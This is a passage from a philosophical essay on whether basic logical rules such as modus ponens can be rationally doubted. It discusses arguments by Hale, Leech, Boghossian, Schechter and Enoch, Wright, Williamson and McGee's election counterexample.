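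The engineer can also reply that perhaps she may use modus ponens without checking it first, until she has some reason to distrust it. Hale considered this reply in 1999, and Barnes (2002) explains his answer in *Hale's Necessity*. Hale says that trusting a rule until it is shown to fail means little unless we could recognise the failure. But to recognise that modus ponens had failed, the engineer would have to reason by some other rule, and that rule might be the one at fault. She would need a third rule to decide between them, and so on, as in the argument against Quine.

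Barnes questions the assumption that we could recognise the failure of every rule that fails. Small children can think, but they cannot recognise the failures of many bad rules, and we may be in the same position with some of our own. The bad rules we have caught do not rule this out, because we would not know about any we had missed. Barnes thinks one could insist that we must be able to recognise whatever is logically possible, but only by making logical possibility depend on our minds.

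Barnes tries to repair the argument by turning Hale's assumption into a condition on justification. Suppose you are watching objects on an assembly line that all look red, and someone tells you they are under a red light. You are no longer justified in believing that they are red, because you no longer have reason to think you could tell if they weren't. Similarly, Barnes says, we are justified in following a rule only if we are justified in believing that we could recognise its failure.

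Barnes's standard seems too strict. If Hale is right that we use the rules for "all" and "if" whenever we look for faults in a rule, we could not recognise a failure of those rules without relying on them. It is then hard to see how anyone could be justified, by that standard, in following them. The engineer's policy of trusting a rule until she has evidence against it therefore seems at least as good as the alternatives.

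González Varela challenges a different assumption, that we need to make suppositions about how things would have been. McFetridge's argument depends on suppositions of this kind, as when we suppose that Oswald had not killed Kennedy and infer that Lyndon Johnson would not have become president. We can also make suppositions about how things in fact are, as when we suppose that Oswald did not in fact kill Kennedy and infer that somebody else did. González Varela says that a determined sceptic could ask whether we really need the first kind. An engineer would find it hard to do without them, but someone who doubts modus ponens may only want to know whether it leads to falsehoods in the world as it is, and for that the second kind may be enough.

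Even if McFetridge's argument succeeds, it does not fill Hale's gap, because it establishes only that we must believe that some rule or other holds under every supposition. We could believe this without being sure of any particular rule, just as someone can be certain that one lottery ticket will win while doubting that any given ticket will. Leech (2023), in *Thinking of necessity*, argues that we need concepts like logical necessity to think at all, but we could have such a concept without knowing which rules are necessary.

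The general belief would not help the engineer in any case, because she needs to trust a particular rule to find out what happens if the cable snaps. Suppose that on Monday she trusts modus ponens without reservation and uses it to examine excluded middle. On Tuesday she trusts other rules, also without reservation, and uses them to examine modus ponens. At every moment she believes that some rule holds under every supposition, yet she doubts every rule at some point. To show that she could not doubt modus ponens in this way, one would have to show that every reasoned doubt uses it, which Hale could not prove.

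### Leech on why we cannot doubt logic

Leech takes these arguments to show that we cannot rationally doubt certain logical principles, or could do so only by giving up too much. She then asks why. Two possible explanations face counterexamples. The first, which she draws from John MacFarlane's reading of Frege, is that the laws of logic are about absolutely everything. But the claim that everything is perceptible is also about absolutely everything, and philosophers often doubt it. The second is that the laws of logic are true no matter what. But many philosophers think that water is H₂O no matter what, and people can still doubt that it is.

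Leech's own explanation is that the laws of logic are constitutive norms of thought, so anything not answerable to them would not be thinking. She tests this against mental states that do not seem to be answerable to logic. In a dream, a dragon might be made entirely of marshmallow and also entirely of dragon flesh. This is odd, but we don't say the dreamer has made a mistake. Leech concludes that dreaming is not thinking, and she finds this plausible because we usually have no control over our dreams.

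Even if Leech is right about thinking, her account implies only that a doubt about a law of logic must itself be subject to logic. It does not explain why we could not have that doubt. A judge who wonders whether the constitution is coherent is still subject to it, and her doubt may be constitutional. To show that a doubt about modus ponens must be irrational, we would have to show that it breaks the laws of logic or undermines itself. Leech relies on Hale and McFetridge to show this, so her explanation cannot fill the gaps in their arguments.

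In *Transcendental Arguments* (1968), Barry Stroud criticised arguments that something must be so because we could not otherwise think or have experiences. He objected that they usually show only that we must believe it. To conclude that it is true, we would have to add that the world depends on how we think, or that a statement has meaning only if we can tell whether it is true. *Logic and the Laws of Thought* faces the same difficulty, and Leech outlines two possible replies without fully defending either.

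On what she calls the "cookie-cutter" view, we give the world its logical shape by thinking about it, as a cutter shapes dough, so the world we experience obeys the laws of logic. This is one of the additions that Stroud said we would need, and few people who worry about logic will find it easier to believe than modus ponens. On the "shape-sorter" view, the world does not depend on how we think, but we can think correctly only about the parts that fit our laws, just as a child's shape-sorter lets through only the blocks that match its holes. There may be other things that we cannot think about, but the laws are true of everything we can think about.

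The shape-sorter view is more modest, but it assumes that some thoughts can fit the laws of thought. Someone who suspects that "if" is incoherent is wondering whether any thought could fit the laws for "if". Leech says that any correct thought will conform to the laws of thought. If "correct" means "correct by those laws", this is trivial, and it does not follow that any such thought is true. If "correct" means "true", we need a reason to believe that true thoughts always obey the laws.

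Hale thinks that a belief can be true and beyond rational doubt without being knowledge, since a person could hold it for a crazy reason. To know it, she must believe it because she cannot see how anyone could intelligibly doubt it. He also says that explaining why we cannot coherently doubt a rule would be worthwhile even if we could not explain how we know that the rule is correct.

### Opting out, and other logics

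Some moral philosophers try to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent, someone who performs actions. David Enoch replied in 2006 by imagining a person who does not care about being an agent and is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever is supposed to generate the requirements. Leech applies the objection to her own view by asking why we should be thinkers rather than "schminkers", who are just like thinkers except that they are not answerable to logic.

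She answers that we cannot become schminkers and still do anything rational, and that we would lose too much if we could. Here she relies on Hanna, who imagines a community that has given up logic. Its members could have no beliefs and no reasons for anything they did. They would act on whatever desires arose, with no reason to care which desires they had.

This is a good answer to someone who proposes to give up logic altogether, but it has less force against someone who wants to change one law. Intuitionists do not accept excluded middle, but they hold beliefs and give reasons as well as anyone else. A person who restricted modus ponens to statements without vague words would not end up in Hanna's community either. Giving up logic would lose us a great deal, which is a practical reason to go on thinking but not evidence that the laws of logic are true.

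Rival logics raise a different problem for Leech. If answering to classical logic is what makes an activity thinking, then an intuitionist, who answers to other laws, seems either not to be thinking or to be doing some other kind of thinking. Leech rejects both conclusions. A review of Sofia Miguens's collection *The Logical Alien* also points out that neither classical logicians nor intuitionists seriously believe that the other side is not thinking logically. It suggests that the two sides share some laws, including non-contradiction, without which they could hardly disagree.

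Leech considers the view that only a shared core of logic constitutes thought, but she thinks that all logical systems have very few principles in common, if any. She also thinks that any further law would be necessary only if it followed from the core, so there would still be one correct set of laws. She therefore accepts that there is one true logic, which binds both intuitionists and classical logicians whether or not they believe in it. On her view, other systems may be interesting mathematics, but they are not laws of thought.

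She adds that some apparent rivals may be misdescribed. If a connective does not obey even simple cases of modus ponens, she would say that it is not a conditional. Quine later said, similarly, that if a translator finds speakers of an unfamiliar language denying a logical truth, this is strong evidence that the translation is wrong. Shapiro has pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with Quine's claim that we could revise any law of logic.

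Leech does not say which logic is the true one, but she says we can find its most basic laws by finding out which principles we cannot rationally doubt. We therefore have to try to doubt modus ponens before we can dismiss a doubt about it on the ground that it is a law of thought. We also cannot settle the matter by refusing to call anything a conditional unless it obeys modus ponens. If "if" turned out to be incoherent, we might be better off reasoning with something that was not, strictly speaking, a conditional.

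### Incoherent norms

A board game might require a player to move on her turn and forbid her to move any piece that is under attack. People might play it for years before someone found all her pieces under attack at once. The rules would then require her to move but forbid every move. Until then, people would still have been playing the game, and its rules would have determined which moves were legal. An activity can therefore have conflicting constitutive norms without the participants noticing.

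The idea of a norm of thought doesn't obviously rule this out. Hale borrows an example from Wright in which Frege presents Basic Law V as a pair of rules, one for introducing extensions and one for eliminating them. Hale says the inconsistency would have been no easier to spot in that form, and that it took Russell's genius to find it. If people can follow inconsistent rules for extensions without noticing, they might also be answerable to inconsistent rules for "if".

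Leech could reply that norms of thought must at least distinguish correct thoughts from incorrect ones. If a set of norms counted every thought as correct, nothing would count as a mistake, and by her test the activity would be no more like thinking than dreaming is. This seems to rule out norms as bad as the tonk rules, if people apply them without restraint. It does not rule out norms that conflict only in unusual cases, as in the board game. If a contradiction implies everything, such norms would in principle allow any conclusion, but a community might still use them to tell good inferences from bad as long as nobody derived the contradiction.

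She could also say that inconsistent norms would not be laws of logic, because laws of logic are true. But then being a constitutive norm of thought is not enough to make something a law of logic.

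## Justifying a rule by possession of its concept (from 1996)

A thinker's right to use modus ponens might depend on her possession of the concept "if", a narrower basis than the nature of thought. Paul Boghossian has defended versions of this idea since 1996. Quine had attacked the notion of an analytic truth, a sentence that is true because of its meaning. In *Epistemic Analyticity* (2003), Boghossian agrees that meaning alone never makes a sentence true. "All squares have four sides" is about squares, and squares make it true. But he thinks understanding a sentence is sometimes enough to justify believing it.

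### From meaning to validity

Boghossian's original argument began with a claim about how logical words get their meanings. We treat certain rules as valid, usually without saying so, and the word then means whatever would make those rules valid. If nothing would, the word has no meaning. Baker, in *Boghossian's Implicit Definition Template*, sets out the argument in a general form. For "if" and modus ponens, it goes like this:

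1. If "if" means what it does, then modus ponens is valid.
2. "If" means what it does.
3. So modus ponens is valid.

Line 2 looks trivial, because people normally know what their own words mean without investigating. Laurence BonJour objects that this knowledge would already depend on knowing the conclusion. Suppose someone introduces the symbol "@" by stipulating that "40 @ 8 = 5" is true. We could take "@" to mean division, but only because we already know that 40 divided by 8 is 5. Boghossian replies that BonJour gives no special reason to deny that people know what they mean in such cases. Someone who uses "and" in the ordinary way can know what it means without first learning that "A and B" implies A.

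That reply is reasonable when nobody doubts that the word has a meaning. Baker describes a harder case, an operator defined by the pair of rules that correspond to Basic Law V. Before 1902 the operator would have seemed to make sense, but on Boghossian's theory it had no meaning, so people would have been wrong to assert line 2 about it. Somebody who suspects that "if" has inconsistent rules therefore cannot treat line 2 as trivial. Baker concludes that the argument subtly begs the question and cannot pass justification from its premises to its conclusion.

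Boghossian had given up line 1 by 2003, because Dummett's example "boche" convinced him that rules can give a word a meaning without being valid. He also saw that an argument of this kind could not explain why people are entitled to reason by modus ponens, since the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 is itself an inference by modus ponens. He needed to explain how having the concept could entitle a thinker to use the rule without any argument.

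### Blind but blameless

Boghossian calls an inference "blind" when the thinker makes it without first asking whether its rule is valid, as he did when he used modus ponens to work out from the calendar that Martha Argerich was playing. He asks how such inferences can justify anything. The Fermat rule shows that validity alone is not enough. *Blind Reasoning* adds BonJour's example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Boghossian thinks we would deny that Norman's belief is justified, because it is irresponsible of him to hold it. He concludes that a justified inference must at least be blameless.

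Gilbert Harman would say that all our beliefs and methods start out blameless and need changing only when they conflict. Boghossian answers that we cannot tell which beliefs conflict until we know which rules of logic to apply. He also refuses simply to list the acceptable rules, because there should be a reason for each rule to be on the list.

Boghossian himself suggests that following certain rules is a condition of having certain concepts. Suppose nobody can think "if p then q" without being disposed to reason by modus ponens. Then nobody could have collected evidence about modus ponens before adopting it, because she could not yet have had the thoughts that the evidence was about. It seems unfair to blame her for reasoning that way without evidence. Boghossian's first version of the principle is therefore that a thinker is entitled to follow any rule she must follow to have one of her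 concepts.

He means a provisional entitlement, which further considerations can defeat. So even if the principle is true, it does not put modus ponens beyond rational doubt.

### The tonk user's proof

A right to use modus ponens would help Boghossian justify the belief that the rule is valid. The truth-table argument that Boghossian gives in *Knowledge of Logic* uses the rule in its last step. If he is already entitled to take that step, the circle may do no harm. But Crispin Wright pointed out, in comments on the paper, that a tonk user can argue in much the same way:

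1. "P tonk Q" is true if and only if "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. (She takes this to state what "tonk" means.)
2. Suppose P.
3. "P" is true. (From 2.)
4. "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. (From 3, by tonk introduction.)
5. "P tonk Q" is true. (From 1 and 4.)
6. P tonk Q. (From 5.)
7. If P, then P tonk Q. (By conditional proof, from the supposition in line 2.)

Line 7 amounts to the claim that tonk introduction is valid. She can defend tonk elimination by reasoning in the opposite direction. She infers from "P tonk Q" that "P" is true tonk "Q" is true, then uses tonk elimination to infer that "Q" is true, and so concludes Q.

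Line 1 uses "tonk" to explain "tonk", which may seem like cheating, but Boghossian's argument does the same with "if". When we put the truth table for "if" into words, we say what is true *if* the parts are true or false.

Boghossian credits Marcus Giaquinto with an even simpler example, a rule that lets us infer "all snow is white" from any statement. Suppose P. By the rule, all snow is white. So if P, then all snow is white. Since P could be any statement, the rule is valid.

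To exclude such arguments, Boghossian requires that the rule be part of what a word means to the thinker. The snow rule isn't part of the meaning of "all", and we understand "all snow is white" well enough to see that the rule is invalid. Tonk's rules don't determine a meaning, because no truth table fits them. In this paper he still held that rules give a word its meaning only if something would make them all valid, so no invalid rule can pass his test.

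This separates the good argument from the bad ones, but the person arguing need not know the fact that separates them. Boghossian explicitly says that modus ponens has to be part of the meaning of "if", but that the thinker does not have to know that it is. The tonk user may find each line of her proof as convincing as the person using modus ponens finds each line of his.

We might tell someone who doubts modus ponens that she must mean something else by "if". But she can deny that the rule is part of the word's meaning, and any argument that it is would use modus ponens. Boghossian concludes that a reason can be genuine even if it cannot persuade a sceptic. He thinks our reasons for believing in other minds and the external world are also of this kind.

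The comparison helps up to a point, but doubt about the external world usually rests on a bare possibility, such as a deceiving demon. Someone who doubts "if" can point to the concept of a set, which apparently did go wrong in the way she fears.

### Boche, aqua and flurg

The principle that possessing a concept entitles a thinker to its rules has clear counterexamples. Boghossian discusses four concepts, each with a rule for applying it and a rule for drawing conclusions from it.

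| Concept | Rule for applying it | Rule for drawing conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| tonk | Infer "A tonk B" from A | Infer B from "A tonk B" |
| boche | Apply it to anyone who is German | Infer that the person is cruel |
| aqua | Apply it to any water | Infer that the stuff is H₂O |
| flurg | Apply it to any elliptic curve | Infer that the curve can be matched with a modular form |

Boghossian imagines that the inventor of "aqua" has a confused theory of water. The inventor thinks that water is made of some further stuff, that this stuff is made of H₂O, and that it needs a name. "Flurg" comes from number theory. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and a modular form is a function with a great deal of symmetry. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture is the claim that every elliptic curve can be matched with a modular form. Wiles proved an important part of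 it while proving Fermat's last theorem, and four other mathematicians completed the proof in 1999.

Making up a word doesn't entitle anyone to believe that water is H₂O, and making up "flurg" could not have replaced Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Schechter and Enoch remark that science and mathematics would be much easier if people could justify beliefs this way.

We might try to save the principle by restricting it to consistent rules. That excludes tonk but not boche, whose rules do not contradict each other. If the rules must also preserve truth, boche fails because plenty of Germans are not cruel, but aqua passes because water is H₂O. Requiring the rules to preserve truth necessarily still does not exclude aqua, if water could not have been anything else, as many philosophers think. Nor does it exclude flurg, since the theorem about elliptic curves is a necessary truth, like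 any theorem. Aqua does fail if we must be able to know without relying on experience that the rules preserve truth, because it took chemistry to discover what water is. Flurg still passes, because the theorem has a proof.

Requiring that a thinker be able to know *directly* that the rules preserve truth would exclude such a long proof, but Schechter and Enoch ask what "directly" could mean here. If it means only that the thinker reasons this way without relying on anything more basic, people could reason with "flurg" in the same way and still not be justified. If it means that she is permitted to reason this way without further support, the restriction is probably correct, but it assumes what it was supposed to explain.

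Restricting the principle to logical concepts fails for a similar reason. Schechter and Enoch invent a logical operator, "!". From p we may infer "!p", and from "!p" we may infer "p and C", where C is a very complicated logical truth. Someone who adopts "!" does not become entitled to believe C. The operator also passes the tests that philosophers devised for tonk. It is conservative over a logic that can already prove C, and we can replace any detour through it with the proof of C. Flurg is likewise conservative over classical mathematics. These tests can show that a rule is harmless, but a thinker who doesn't know that it is harmless may have no right to rely on it.

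### Peacocke's requirement

Christopher Peacocke denies that bad rules define concepts at all. On his view, there must be something a concept could refer to that would make all its rules preserve truth. A familiar truth function meets this requirement for "and", but no truth function meets it for "tonk". No property meets it for "boche" either, because the property would have to belong to every German and to nobody who is not cruel. If he is right, "tonk" and "boche" do not express concepts, so there is no concept in either case that could entitle its possessor to anything.

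Boghossian once accepted this requirement but came to find it unbelievable that racists who use such words fail to express complete thoughts. Schechter and Enoch make the same point with "chaste" and "blasphemous". Someone who thinks these words involve false value judgements can still admit that people have believed others to be chaste. Peacocke's requirement would also allow flurg, which could refer to the property of being an elliptic curve.

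One of Schechter and Enoch's notes gives a better example for the question of whether "if" could be incoherent. They say that although the rules for "naive set" are neither consistent nor conservative, the term plausibly stands for a genuine concept, because we attribute beliefs about naive sets to the early developers of set theory. This seems right at least about Frege. If he had no genuine concept of an extension, it is hard to say what he believed before June 1902 or what Russell showed to be false.

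Boghossian still denies that anybody can possess the concept tonk. He says that a person following its rules would have to be prepared to infer anything from anything, and that we would no longer recognise this as belief or inference. That is plausible about tonk, but we cannot say the same about Frege, who worked with extensions for years and drew mostly sensible conclusions. If our concept of "if" were incoherent, we would be more like Frege than like a tonk user, since nobody infers everything from everything.

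Peacocke hoped that his requirement would also explain why concepts entitle us to their rules. If the rules of every genuine concept preserve truth, then following them can never lead anyone astray, and he wrote that "this is as good as justification can get". But Norman's clairvoyance never leads him astray either. Schechter and Enoch add that, if preserving truth were enough for justification, we could explain why we are entitled to use modus ponens by saying that it preserves truth, without mentioning concepts.

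### Concepts with an "if" in front

In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian treats aqua and flurg as real concepts that are badly designed. To possess the concept aqua, a chemist must be prepared to believe that aqua exists. Even if she is certain that it does, she should want a word that lets her ask whether she is mistaken and lets her colleagues disagree with her. Ordinary scientific words allow this. A physicist in 1940 could fully understand "neutrino" and still doubt that neutrinos existed.

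Boghossian explains the difference with a device that goes back to Russell and Frank Ramsey. Write T(neutrino) for everything that the theory of neutrinos says about them. We can split the theory into two claims:

- Something fits the theory: ∃F T(F).
- If something fits the theory, neutrinos do: ∃F T(F) → T(neutrino).

To possess the concept, a person needs to accept only the conditional claim. She can leave physicists to find out whether anything fits the theory.

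We can treat flurg in the same way. Let T(F) be short for "every elliptic curve has F, and everything that has F can be matched with a modular form". The conditional version of flurg then has these rules:

- From "there is a property F such that T(F), and x has F", infer "x is flurg".
- From "x is flurg", infer "there is a property F such that T(F), and x has F".

To show that a curve is flurg, a mathematician must now first show that some property connects elliptic curves with modular forms. But if she can show that, she already knows that every elliptic curve can be matched with a modular form, so she can no longer derive the theorem just from using the word. A conditional version of "boche" would be equally harmless. Since no property belongs to all Germans and only to cruel people, a speaker could use the word to say, truly, that nobody is boche.

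Boghossian concludes that whenever a concept has a conditional version, we should use that version, and the unconditional one is defective. This is sensible for sets. A mathematician in 1900 could have said that *if* any objects satisfy naive comprehension, sets do, and then asked whether any objects satisfy it. So even before anybody had found the contradiction, the teacher who took comprehension to be part of the concept of a set was not entitled to accept it merely for that reason.

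A conditional version of "if" itself would have to be something like "If some truth function makes modus ponens and conditional proof valid, then 'if' expresses it." A person who did not yet have the concept "if" could not understand this sentence, so someone with no more basic way of expressing conditionals has no conditional version of "if" to use. Boghossian infers that it cannot be irresponsible for such a person to reason by modus ponens. His revised principle is that a thinker is entitled to the rules of any concept that is not defective, and he counts "if" as not defective. He admits that he has no systematic theory of which other logical concepts we need in order to state conditional versions.

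Timothy Williamson objected that a thinker could make "neutrino" conditional without using any logical words, by following a rule that takes her from any premise of the form T(A) to T(neutrino). In *Epistemic Analyticity*, Boghossian replies that she would then only be relabeling a concept she already had. He has in mind someone who follows the rules for "boche" only because she already believes that some property connects being German with being cruel, a belief for which she needs "some" and "if".

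That is a fair answer, but most people also have "not" and "and", so a person could say, "It is not the case both that some truth function makes these rules valid and that 'if' does not express it." She would then have a conditional version of "if", and by Boghossian's standard perhaps she ought to use it. He avoids this result only for thinkers who do not explain "if" by other logical words. It seems odd that a person's right to modus ponens should depend on that. His argument may show that we cannot replace all our logical concepts with conditional versions at once, but it does not show that we cannot replace "if".

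Having no alternative to a concept also doesn't guarantee that the concept is a good one. Suppose that "if" had inconsistent rules and nobody had noticed. People who took it as basic would still have no conditional version of it, so it would pass Boghossian's test. He says he is concerned only with blamelessness, and he leaves open whether an inference must also be valid to justify its conclusion. If it need not be valid, people with an incoherent "if" would be entitled to rules from which everything follows. Requiring validity would make their entitlement depend on a further fact, which they cannot discover just by possessing the concept.

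### Sorting the rules and explaining them

Schechter and Enoch grant, for the sake of argument, that some version of this test sorts the good rules from the bad. They still deny that it is the basic explanation of why we are justified in using modus ponens. A theory of concepts describes what a person must do to have certain thoughts, and nothing follows from this about how she ought to reason. The example of flurg shows that only some constitutive rules entitle their users to rely on them, so we need to know why those rules do. If all of them did, we might accept that as a basic principle.

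Boghossian's answer relies on several other principles: that we should not close off reasonable questions in advance, that nobody is to blame for what she could not avoid, and that a blameless way of forming beliefs is a justified one. As Schechter and Enoch point out, none of these principles mentions concepts. If they are true, they should apply equally to ways of forming beliefs that we cannot avoid for some other reason, and these principles, rather than facts about meaning, explain why those ways of forming beliefs are justified.

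This objection seems correct. It also shows how much depends on the last principle, that whatever is blameless is justified. That principle is easy to doubt. If a hypnotist makes a man believe that it is Tuesday, the man may be blameless, but nothing supports his belief.

Schechter and Enoch also want a single explanation for all our basic ways of forming beliefs, and meaning cannot provide one. Small children are justified in relying on memory before they have the concept of the past. A person can have the concept of an explanation without being inclined to believe the best explanation of what she sees. Schechter and Enoch think it would be strange if our right to use modus ponens came from meaning and our right to trust memory came from something else. This point is weaker, because memory and logic are different enough that their justifications might differ too. They say only that we should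 not give up on a unified account too soon, and they offer one of their own, based on projects that we are rationally required to pursue.

Their remaining objection is that we are sometimes required to draw a conclusion, not just permitted to. Suppose a doctor believes that if her patient takes a certain blood thinner, aspirin is dangerous for him, and she believes that he takes it. She would be making a serious mistake if she suspended judgement about whether aspirin is dangerous for him. But the claim that it is blameless to reason by modus ponens implies only that she may conclude that it is. A defender could reply that part of possessing the concept "if" is being required to draw such conclusions. Schechter and Enoch answer that this explains very little, because it derives one claim about how she ought to reason from another claim of nearly the same kind.

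They also return to the idea that made the project attractive, which is that nobody could have checked modus ponens before using it. A thinker may have had to reason by the rule before she could question it, but she can question it now. How she acquired the concept does not show that she still needs no answer.

### Boghossian's second thoughts and Wright's assessment

In *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic* (2012), Boghossian defends the project against Williamson and Paolo Casalegno, who had described people who seem to understand a logical word without making the inference that supposedly constitutes understanding it. But in *What is inference?*, published the same year, he warns that a correct account of inference threatens to undermine the kind of story he had told about concepts.

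He announced a bigger change in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020). In *Knowledge of Logic* he had dismissed rational intuition, the supposed ability to see directly that something must be so, as a name for the mystery rather than a solution to it. He now thinks that any complete account of a priori knowledge needs intuitions, and that they are less obscure than he had supposed. He still believes that understanding alone justifies some beliefs, but he says that an account based on constitutive rules needs a further principle to get from the claim that accepting something is part of having a concept to the claim that the thinker is justified in accepting it. He calls it a "non-trivial question" whether any such principle is true. Schechter and Enoch had said much the same about the need for such a link.

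Bringing back intuition makes doubts about logic harder to answer. According to Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, Boghossian now gives intuition a role in our knowledge of all fundamental principles about what we ought to do or think, including principles of rationality. If so, our knowledge of the principle that we ought to reason by modus ponens may rest partly on how things strike us, and the parallel postulate also once struck people as obvious.

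Wright thinks Boghossian identified an excellent problem, and doubts that anyone had stated it clearly before. He raises three worries about the solution, though he allows that there may be good answers to them. One concerns a dog described by the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. The dog is chasing an animal and reaches a three-way fork in the road. It sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog may have reasoned well, but it is hard to believe that it has the concept "or", so it cannot owe its right to reason this way to possessing that concept.

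Wright's next worry is more important for someone who doubts a law of logic. He asks why knowing that some concepts are defective does not "up the ante". Perhaps responsible thinkers should now do what they can to make sure their own concepts are sound before relying on them. Boghossian could answer that the existence of some defective concepts gives us no specific reason to suspect "if", just as a shopkeeper who knows that some banknotes are forged need not test every note. But she should test a note that resembles the forgeries she has seen, so we would have to decide how closely "if" resembles "set".

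The third worry is that Boghossian has explained only why blind inference is not irresponsible. When we infer that Argerich is playing today, we want our evidence for the premises to become evidence for the conclusion. Being beyond criticism for drawing the conclusion is not enough for that.

Wright thinks part of the account survives. Speakers normally owe it to one another to use words in accordance with the concepts they express, unless they have a reason to opt out, such as moral disgust at "boche". So following a constitutive rule is by default not irresponsible, even if understanding the word does not strictly require it. This modest claim is probably true, but it would apply equally to the teacher in 1900 if her colleagues all used "set" as naive comprehension allows. She would have been cooperating with them by reasoning as they did, but that would have given her no evidence that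 comprehension was true.

### Someone who cannot tell

Imagine two communities that both use the word "if" and regard modus ponens as part of its meaning. In one, the rules for "if" are coherent. In the other, people learn an extra rule for "if", and together the rules lead to a contradiction so hard to derive that nobody has found it. People in both communities find modus ponens irresistible and can give the argument from the truth table. If they take "if" as basic, none of them can state a conditional version of it.

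On the view Boghossian defended in *Knowledge of Logic*, only the first community is entitled to its rules. On the view in *Blind Reasoning*, both communities are blameless. Neither view helps a member of either community find out which one she lives in. If she worries about this, Boghossian can tell her only that she is entitled to her rules if her concept is sound, or that she is blameless for using them even if it is not.

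Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, quotes an earlier complaint of Wright's along these lines. Wright objects that Boghossian may have explained how a person can know that a rule is valid, but not what entitles her to claim that she knows it. Demont goes further and says that being justified is worthless to a thinker who cannot also claim to be justified. This is too strong. A child who infers that the shop is shut learns something useful, even if she cannot defend her inference. But an adult who suspects that "if" is incoherent wants to know whether she may claim that it is coherent, and explaining how the child's inference is justified does little to answer that question.

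She does have a good reason to trust "if", since people have used it for thousands of years without finding a contradiction in its rules alone. But merely possessing the concept does not give her this reason, because she could have possessed the concept just as fully if people had found a contradiction.

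## Understanding a logical word while rejecting its rule (from 2003)

In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian thinks that nobody can think "if p then q" without being disposed to reason by modus ponens. In the same work, Timothy Williamson replies that anyone who understands the word "if" has the concept it expresses, and that some people understand such words while rejecting the inferences that supposedly come with them. If Williamson is right, Boghossian cannot explain our right to modus ponens by saying that we must follow it to have the concept of "if".

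### Peter, Stephen and the vixens

Williamson's best-known examples, from his book *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), concern the idea that anyone who understands certain sentences, such as "every vixen is a female fox", agrees to them. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson had defended a similar idea against Quine. Suppose a man tells us that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types. We don't believe him, though we might if the child explained the theory to us. If he tells us that the child is an adult, and means it literally, we conclude that he doesn't know what one of his words means.

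In *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, Wikforss recounts Williamson's answer. The man might believe that the local water is so polluted that it slows people's development, and that many three-year-olds pretend to be eighteen so that they can vote. He would be foolish to believe this, but he would still know what "adult" means.

Williamson also takes an even simpler sentence, "every vixen is a vixen", and imagines someone called Peter who doubts it. Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and the Internet has led him to believe that there are no vixens. His view of "every" is respectable, since Aristotle's logic allows the step from "every Greek is mortal" to "some Greek is mortal". Believing that there are no vixens is a silly mistake, but one about animals.

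Another of Williamson's characters, Stephen, believes in vixens but worries about vagueness. Some distant ancestors of foxes were borderline cases of foxes, and Stephen thinks "it is a vixen" is neither true nor false of a female borderline case. He uses truth tables devised by the logician S. C. Kleene, on which a conditional has no truth value if neither of its parts has one. So "if it is a vixen, it is a vixen" is also neither true nor false of such an animal. Stephen doesn't accept "every vixen is a vixen" because he thinks it is true only if that conditional is true of everything.

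Peter and Stephen talk about foxes much as everyone else does, and they can explain and defend their odd opinions in ordinary English. Williamson says that a speaker can make up for being unorthodox on one point by being orthodox on many others, so no single sentence works as a test of understanding. Wikforss rightly finds it implausible to call such people incompetent.

*Williamson on Conceptual Truth* (2006), a blog post about an earlier version of the argument, complains that hardly anyone defends the view Williamson attacks, that whoever understands a conceptual truth knows it. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls such a link between understanding and knowledge "strict" because it allows no exceptions. A philosopher could hold instead that understanding a conceptual truth gives a person good reason to believe it, whether or not she does. Peter would then have good reason to believe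 that every vixen is a vixen, and would be neglecting it because of his theory. This is a fair defence of the idea that understanding can justify belief, but it does not help *Blind Reasoning*, where Boghossian relies on a strict link between having the concept "if" and using modus ponens.

Peter and Stephen are not ideal examples here, because neither rejects modus ponens. On Kleene's tables, if "p" and "if p then q" are both true, then so is "q". They reject the usual ways of establishing sentences that contain "every" and "if". Williamson's example of someone who rejects modus ponens is a real person.

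### McGee and the 1980 election

Shortly before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, considers what someone who had read the polls should have thought of this argument:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
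2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Suppose she gave Reagan a 70% chance, Carter 28% and Anderson 2%. She should be sure of line 1, because Reagan and Anderson are the only Republicans running. She should think line 2 fairly likely, at 72%. But if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson has only 2 of the remaining 30 points, or about a 7% chance, so she should not believe line 3.

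McGee gives two more examples. In the first, he sees what looks like a large fish struggling in a net. He believes that it is a fish, and that if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it's a lungfish. But he does not believe that if it has lungs, it's a lungfish, because lungfish are rare and it would more probably be a porpoise. In the second, his Uncle Otto has dug a mine in the backyard, where gold and silver are the only valuable things he could find, and he will almost certainly find neither. McGee believes that Otto will find no gold, and that if Otto finds no gold, then if the mine makes him rich, silver will be the reason. But he has no grounds for thinking that if the mine makes Otto rich, silver will be the reason, since gold is just as likely.

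All three arguments start from a conditional that contains another conditional. McGee points out that English speakers accept sentences of this kind because they follow a rule called exportation, which goes from "if p and q, then r" to "if p, then if q then r". He proves that exportation and modus ponens, together with ordinary classical logic, make "if p then q" equivalent to "not p, or q". The main idea of the proof is easy to see in the election case:

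1. If Reagan or Anderson will win, and Reagan won't, then Anderson will. (A logical truth.)
2. If Reagan or Anderson will win, then if Reagan won't, Anderson will. (From 1, by exportation.)
3. Reagan or Anderson will win. (From the polls.)
4. If Reagan won't win, Anderson will. (From 2 and 3, by modus ponens.)

So line 4 follows from line 3. If "if" is that weak, line 4 means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which is 72% likely, and there is no counterexample. According to *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox*, people who have studied the example seem to agree on this, though they still disagree about whether it refutes modus ponens. McGee doesn't object to using "if" this way in science, but he denies that we use it this way now, since nobody who had read the polls would have accepted line 4.

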